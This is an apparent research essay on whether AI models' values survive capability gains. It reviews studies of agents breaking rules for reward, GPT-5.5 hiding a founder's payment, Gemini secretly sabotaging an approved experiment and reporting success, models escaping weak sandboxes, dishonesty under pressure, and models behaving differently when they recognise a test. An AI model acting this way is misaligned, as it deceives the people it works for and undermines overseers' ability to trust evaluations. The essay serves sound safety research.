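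Shen trained one copy of the model with a reward for work alone. For another copy, he subtracted 1 from the reward whenever the agent broke a rule at any point in a run. A "profitable" violation is one that earns more reward than any permitted run could:

| | Before training | Reward for work | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done with a larger allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |
| Work done with a small allowance | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
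| Runs with a profitable violation (small allowance) | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Runs with any violation (small allowance) | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would conclude that both kinds of training had gone well. Even in a run where only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations, the rate of profitable violations reached 97.9% after 128 rounds of updates.

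In one matched pair of tasks, the copy with the penalty made 9 requests under the small allowance and 17 under the larger one, without a violation in either, so it had not simply learned to make few requests. Shen then tested it on 32 tasks of a different kind, in which an agent prepares something for release and the owner changes the rules about evidence or approval along the way. It finished without a violation in 57 of 64 runs (89.1%), compared with 34 (53.1%) for the copy rewarded for work alone. In tasks where an approval created new duties, the rates were 62.5% and 27.1%.

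These gaps may overstate how much good conduct transferred. The comparison model's training had just rewarded rule-breaking, so some of the difference could be harm that the penalty prevented. In the 32 release tasks, every version of the model, including the untrained one, did all the real work. Differences in skill therefore can't explain the gaps, but this also means that the new tasks were within the original model's ability. They differed from the training tasks in the kind of rule, the setting and the order of events.

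### Harder cases in value training

Longer tasks continue to expose failures that earlier training missed. After Anthropic reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues looked for new failures in simulated workplaces in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026). In one run, GPT-5.5 helped a founder close his start-up. It sent investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, left a $35,000 payment to the founder out of a reply, and deleted the payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when he asked it to falsify board minutes. Each earlier request looked like office work, and the agent had to connect several files to see the fraud. In another run of the same scenario, it made the connection and refused to send the figure.

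A second scenario required more technical skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that its simulated team had approved. It discovered that the training program would load a stored file without checking it, planted a file of zeros that made the experiment ineffective, and reported success. It secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did so once, and ten other models never did in 200 runs. An agent unable to find the weakness in the program could only have objected, refused or interfered more openly, and a grader might have praised its frankness. Lynch and colleagues tailored their scenarios to provoke failures, partly in Gemini, which remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, so the rates don't indicate how often models do this in real use.

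An obvious remedy is to include harder and longer tasks in value training. Kordi and colleagues' findings favour training on a range of difficulties, though they concern correct answers rather than conduct. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes adding high-stakes decisions. For example, a user might argue convincingly that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control, or the model might realise that it could influence people to run the world better. The essay also recommends varying details that shouldn't matter, such as a task's length and setting, and suggests that a small proportion of such examples might be enough.

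None of these studies compared easy and hard value training in the same format. Shen's tasks would suit this comparison. One group of models would receive the penalty only on short workflows, and another on both short and long ones, with the same number of graded choices. Both groups would then learn to complete even longer workflows, using tasks where breaking a rule brings no advantage. If the second group broke fewer rules than the first on these longer workflows when doing so brought an advantage, the harder cases would have helped values carry over to a new ability.

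Harder tasks are also harder to grade. In Shen's analysis, a penalty λ makes obedience the best policy only if it exceeds the extra reward g from breaking the rule. His software records every violation. If graders catch only a share q of them, the condition becomes

qλ > g.

Suppose breaking a rule gains a model 0.3 and the penalty for being caught is 1. If graders catch 90% of violations on short tasks, the expected penalty is 0.9, so the model does better by obeying. If they catch only 20% on long tasks, the expected penalty is 0.2, and adding long tasks to training would teach the model to break rules in them. A penalty of 2 would in theory make obeying the better choice again, but it would also double the penalty for every false accusation and could teach the model to avoid legitimate work. Hase and colleagues found that, for training abilities, accurately labelled easy examples can be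 better than hard examples with more errors, and the same may be true for conduct.

Another limit is that training agents in realistic settings takes far more labour and computing power than training on conversations, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out. The essay on broadening the training set raises a different worry, about training a model to reach particular conclusions about its own goals. If most of the model's other training rewards the pursuit of power, teaching it "I am a helpful assistant" in a few lessons amounts to lying to it, and a model that reasons well may eventually notice.

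## Whether values hold across training checkpoints and model generations

Researchers can check whether later training overturns what a model learned earlier by saving checkpoints during training and giving each one the same test. They can also compare finished models of different sizes or release dates. Those comparisons cover larger gains in ability than checkpoints do, but developers usually change much else between models.

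### Opinions during post-training

Bhatia and colleagues tracked the opinions that models express as post-training proceeds. They prepared 550 questions from prompts written by people in 75 countries, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. Every checkpoint they tested answered each question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand, and agreement was 92%.

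Averaging the probabilities over all the answers on a topic gives a stance distribution, such as 30% support, 50% neutral and 20% opposition. Drift magnitude is the change in one stance's probability v over a stage of training:

M = v(end) − v(start).

Drift time is the share of the stage's training steps that pass before the probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest value. If support rises from 30% to 45% in a 1,000-step stage and comes within the margin of error of its peak at step 90, the drift magnitude is 0.15 and the drift time is 0.09.

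Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models, with three to eight billion parameters, on two public datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, and 72% of the dataset's relevant examples are neutral. Alpaca consists of synthetic instructions and responses, and 67% of its relevant examples are supportive. On immigration, WildChat made the smallest Llama model 38 percentage points more neutral, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely changed the same model's neutrality but raised its support by 15 points. People usually train on these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, so training intended to build ability can also set a model's opinions.

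The next training stage was preference optimisation, which Bhatia and colleagues conclude rarely changes the values set by fine-tuning. Their figures are less uniform than that conclusion suggests. They compared PPO, which is commonly used for RLHF; direct preference optimisation (DPO); and SimPO, which doesn't compare the model with its starting copy. The table shows the change in support, in percentage points, after training on a popular preference dataset.

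| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

DPO also raised opposition by 10 points on both immigration and climate change. Several of these changes are as large as the 15-point rise from fine-tuning on Alpaca, so the conclusion tends to hold but has clear exceptions.

The tendency arises because the preferred and rejected responses in the usual preference datasets mostly differ in style or length and express similar opinions, so training on them does little to change a model's own. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues generated a supportive and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. DPO training that favoured the supportive responses raised one model's support for immigration by 53 points, and SimPO raised it by 15. PPO had almost no effect, probably because its penalty keeps the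 model close to its starting copy, and weakening the penalty allowed more drift.

So the opinions lasted mainly because later training seldom rewarded one opinion over another. Reinforcement learning on tasks can favor one kind of conduct much more strongly, as it did in Shen's workplace tasks when breaking a rule earned more reward. Bhatia and colleagues cite later work on Google's Gemini that found a similar pattern for safety, where fine-tuning was again the decisive stage. That finding doesn't remove the worry about task rewards.

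Opinions on political topics are also a narrow test of values. The model has no task that opposing immigration would help it complete. A more capable model has the same three choices as a weaker one, so new abilities don't add a tempting option. Thoughtful people disagree about the answers, and a move from support to neutrality is not clearly better or worse. Averaging can also hide changes. If support rises by 40 points on half the immigration questions and falls by 40 on the other half, the drift magnitude is zero.

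Bhatia and colleagues checked that fine-tuning had not damaged the models' general abilities, but they weren't trying to make the models much more capable between checkpoints. Their results therefore concern whether values survive more training, which is easier than surviving a large gain in ability.

### Stories about AI before reasoning training

In OpenAI's midtraining study, Tomek Korbak and colleagues tried to shape a model's values before training its reasoning. They made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. One trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs choose an aligned action, another trained on the same number in which AIs choose a misaligned action, and the third skipped this step. The documents imitate texts such as news articles, textbook chapters and film plots, and they describe why the AI rejected the alternative. In one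 film plot, an AI that monitors a data centre must choose between deception and honesty when reviewing another AI's code.

All three versions then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training, which could have strengthened or masked the effect of the documents. Afterwards the versions scored similarly on tests of science and competitive programming, so differences in ability can't explain differences in their conduct.

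The researchers tested conduct at three levels of resemblance to the documents:

| Kind of test | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action in a fictional scenario | Best with aligned documents, worst with misaligned ones |
| Chat | Deception in realistic ChatGPT conversations, blackmail, removal of safety checks | Mostly similar for both sets of documents, and never worse than with neither |
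| Agent tasks | Secretly breaking rules, programming problems with no honest solution | No significant difference on average |

Even within the multiple-choice tests, the documents had less influence on questions drawn from an AI safety textbook than on the questions that the documents' creators had started from. Results on the agent tests were mixed. The version trained on aligned documents did best on tests of falsifying logs and colluding with other agents, but worst on one that involved checking long documents.

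Some of the chat results are odd. On a benchmark of concern for human well-being, the version trained on misaligned documents did better than the one trained on aligned documents, and both did better than the version trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that any documents about AI misconduct may make the subject more prominent to a model, which could then learn good conduct faster. They might also make a model better at noticing when it is being tested.

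Alignment scores rose during reinforcement learning on every chat test except blackmail, although nothing in that training was meant to improve behavior. Reasoning training also tended to reduce the harm done by the misaligned documents. A simple version of the sharp left turn argument predicts the opposite, that greater ability weakens good behavior.

But part of the rise may reflect better reasoning rather than a change in values. The well-being benchmark presents difficult trade-offs and grades responses partly on their attention to long-term consequences, which a better reasoner will notice more often even if it cares no more about them. An improvement in the blackmail scenario would have been more persuasive evidence about values. Avoiding blackmail doesn't take that skill, and the model has a reason to misbehave because it faces replacement.

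This experiment first tried to shape the model's values and then increased its abilities, which is the order the thesis about capability distance requires. But stories are a weak substitute for grading the model's conduct. If the stories never influenced what the model does as an agent, the later training had no value to overturn. The tests also became less like the documents in format as they called for more of the newly trained abilities, so the fading could be due to distance in either format or capability.

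OpenAI says 340 million tokens may have been too few. The kind of text probably matters too, since Kutasov and colleagues needed far fewer tokens when they trained on advice conversations that explained their principles. A stronger version of OpenAI's experiment would start with that kind of value training, confirm that it works in agent tasks, and only then train the model's reasoning. If good conduct declined while the agent tasks stayed the same, researchers could attribute the decline to the later training.

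### Larger models and honesty

Early comparisons of models of different sizes were discouraging. Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them, and that more RLHF made models express a stronger wish to avoid shutdown. Those models were much weaker than current ones, and most of the tests recorded what the models said about themselves.

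MASK, a benchmark from 2025, measures honesty separately from knowledge. The model first answers a question asked neutrally, which establishes what it believes. It then gets a prompt that gives it a reason to say something else, such as a role that calls for a false statement. The model counts as lying if it contradicts its own belief, even if that belief is wrong. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest. In a test that only compared answers with the facts, their extra knowledge could have looked like honesty.

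Claude Mythos 5.1, released in 2026, is a more recent example. Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed system prompt instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Greater knowledge doesn't prevent this failure, since the model already knew the statements were false.

### Successive Claude models in a weak sandbox

The results for sandboxes are much more encouraging. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something useful just outside it, such as a login or a file that would help finish the work. The prompt never gives the model permission to leave, but it may mention a deadline or ask for a thorough search.

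Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that Siren tests every model on the same fixed set of more than 1,700 scenarios. Anthropic ran six models without its product safeguards. It counted "misaligned use" when a model used outside material in a way no reasonable reading of the task allowed. A separate test, with more than 1,800 scenarios, measured how often models used outside material at all.

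| Model | Misaligned use in Siren | Use of outside material in the separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 25.8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% | – |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.6–1.6% | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.6–1.6% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 0.6–1.6% | 3.1% |

The ranges cover Mythos 5.2 and the whole 5.5 series, including Haiku 5.5. The difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 0.6 percentage points with 1,800 scenarios per model. The difference between Mythos 5 and its successors is far too large to be due to chance.

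The newer models still reached outside the sandbox in 21 to 32% of Siren scenarios, but misaligned use occurred in at most 1.6%. Less than 8% of the cases in which these models reached outside therefore ended in misaligned use, even using the highest rate of misaligned use and the lowest rate of reaching outside (1.6/21). As with attempted and completed violations, the measured rate depends on which action an evaluator counts.

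Mythos 5.2 improved greatly in both ability and conduct, so a lack of skill does not explain its better behaviour. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. A Mozilla engineer said that it roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches for Firefox flaws. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the underlying model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

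The newer models' improvement doesn't show that old values carried over to new abilities, because Anthropic trained each model anew. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), Anthropic isn't sure why the models improved but suspects that examples and training environments about respecting boundaries contributed. If so, Anthropic corrected the problem at the new level of ability, as the small-steps argument recommends.

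Misaligned use also seems to depend more on when Anthropic trained a model than on how capable the model is. It differs by only one percentage point across the four newest models, even though Haiku and Sonnet models are smaller and cheaper than Opus and Mythos. Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, it differs by at least 24 points.

Siren also provides little evidence about abilities that only the newest model has. Mythos 5 found a way out in at least a quarter of the scenarios, so an older model could find many of the exits. In better sandboxes, finding an exit may take skill that no earlier model had. When Anthropic reviewed evaluations run in its own sandbox tooling, it found that models had used some misconfigurations, but none had broken through the boundary to reach outside resources. If a later model can do that, its behavior at the weak boundaries in Siren may not predict what it does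 with a newly discovered flaw.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect. Faisal reports that removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate of reaching outside by at most six points. Removing passages that gave a model wide powers over its computer, or that asked for an exhaustive search and a list of the places it had looked, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. When the prompt named the type of sandbox and listed six rules, every model was 68 to 96% less likely to reach outside.

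Even Mythos 5 respected a boundary much more often when someone had described it clearly. The newer models seem better at respecting boundaries they have to infer, perhaps partly because they are more capable. A model that understands what a sandbox is for can work out that a login outside it is off limits, while a less perceptive model may treat that login as part of a thorough search.

### What an overall improvement can hide

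The figures start with Mythos 5, so they can't show whether conduct became worse before it improved. When Anthropic released that model, its automated audit found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. Siren later recorded misaligned use by Mythos 5 in more than a quarter of scenarios. The two results needn't conflict, because the audit covered many kinds of conduct, while Siren's scenarios are designed to tempt models. But Opus 4.8 was not among the six models tested in Siren. If it would have shown much less misaligned use than Mythos 5, the audit missed a decline in conduct that came with greater ability.

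Behavior can also improve in one respect and worsen in another. Opus 5.5 rarely misused what it found outside a sandbox, but as an agent it refused malicious requests less often than any other model that Anthropic compared in its system card. It also helped more often than the others with harmless security work and with work that could serve good or bad ends, so it may just have been more willing to help in general. In longer conversations, it handled questions about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but it handled questions about surveillance and influence operations worse.

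Respecting a sandbox and refusing a malicious user are different tendencies, and a developer may train them with different data. An overall alignment score could rise from one model to the next while one of these tendencies weakened. To compare generations, evaluators need separate results for each tendency, preferably on tasks every model can complete.

### When the model recognises the test

An ability gained later, such as test recognition (a model's ability to tell that it is probably being evaluated), can also change what a familiar test measures. Suppose the earlier assistant in the locked-data case mistakes a mock database for a real one and leaves the password alone in 90% of the runs in which it finds the password. A later assistant notices that all the customers have invented phone numbers, concludes that this is a test, and leaves the password alone in 99% of such runs. Its score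 has improved, but it may still use the password in 10% of real cases.

In a treacherous turn, a model would exploit this difference deliberately, but a score can be misleading even if the model has no such plan. Developers train models on scenarios that resemble well-known tests, so a model may have learned to be careful only in such scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5's good results on blackmail tests were misleading for this reason.

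Models appear to be recognizing tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits in which an investigator examines a model's internal activity and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced an actual choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

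A model's written reasoning can understate how often the model suspects it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. Researchers found this only by examining the network's internal activity.

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says little about how test recognition changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. A simple calculation puts a limit on how much it could hide. Let a be the share of scenarios in which a model recognises the test, and let r₁ and r₀ be its misconduct rates when it does and doesn't. The measured rate is

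m = a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, so r₁ is zero. If it recognises a test in 43% of scenarios (a) and its measured rate of misbehaviour (m) is 1.6%, the highest for the newer models in Siren, then its rate when it doesn't recognise a test (r₀) is about 2.8%. This is almost twice the measured rate but far below the 25.8% for Mythos 5. For r₀ to be 25.8% with the same measured rate, the model would have to recognise a test in about 94% of scenarios.

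But the 43% comes from a general audit, and the share in Siren could be different. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 almost always considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this without acting on it, so we can't simply use such a figure as the value of *a* in the equation. Still, the finding makes it hard to separate improved conduct from increased test recognition.

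Test recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that judges its environment to be simulated may attack a computer there, although it would leave a real one alone. Anthropic's preliminary explanation of the summer security incidents was of this kind. For such a model, r₁ is higher than r₀, and the measured rate overstates misconduct in real use.

Evaluators could estimate the effect of test recognition by running each scenario in two versions that differ only in how artificial they look. If a newer model outperforms an older one by the same margin in both versions, test recognition is unlikely to explain its advantage. If the advantage appears only in the artificial version, the newer model may just be better at spotting tests. The comparison depends on the more realistic version being convincing, which becomes harder to achieve as models improve.

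Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, tested how four models behaved and whether they could recognise a test. The models, which included GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, acted as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, with chances to sabotage safety research. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models couldn't reliably distinguish real tasks run through its testing software from the original deployment data, although the scenarios written to test safety remained somewhat recognisable.

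Arguments for a model's safety can depend on the model not yet being able to reason subtly about evaluation. Anthropic (2025) cited its models' limited ability to do this as part of its case that they lacked consistent dangerous goals. Such an argument weakens as the ability grows, even if the model's test scores stay the same. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes, and that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

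The UK AI Security Institute found no sabotage of research by the three Claude models it tested. It warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the institute's current method might not catch this. That confidence would depend on the model's ability, so a model that doesn't attempt sabotage because it expects to fail could do so after its skills improve, even if its values stay the same.
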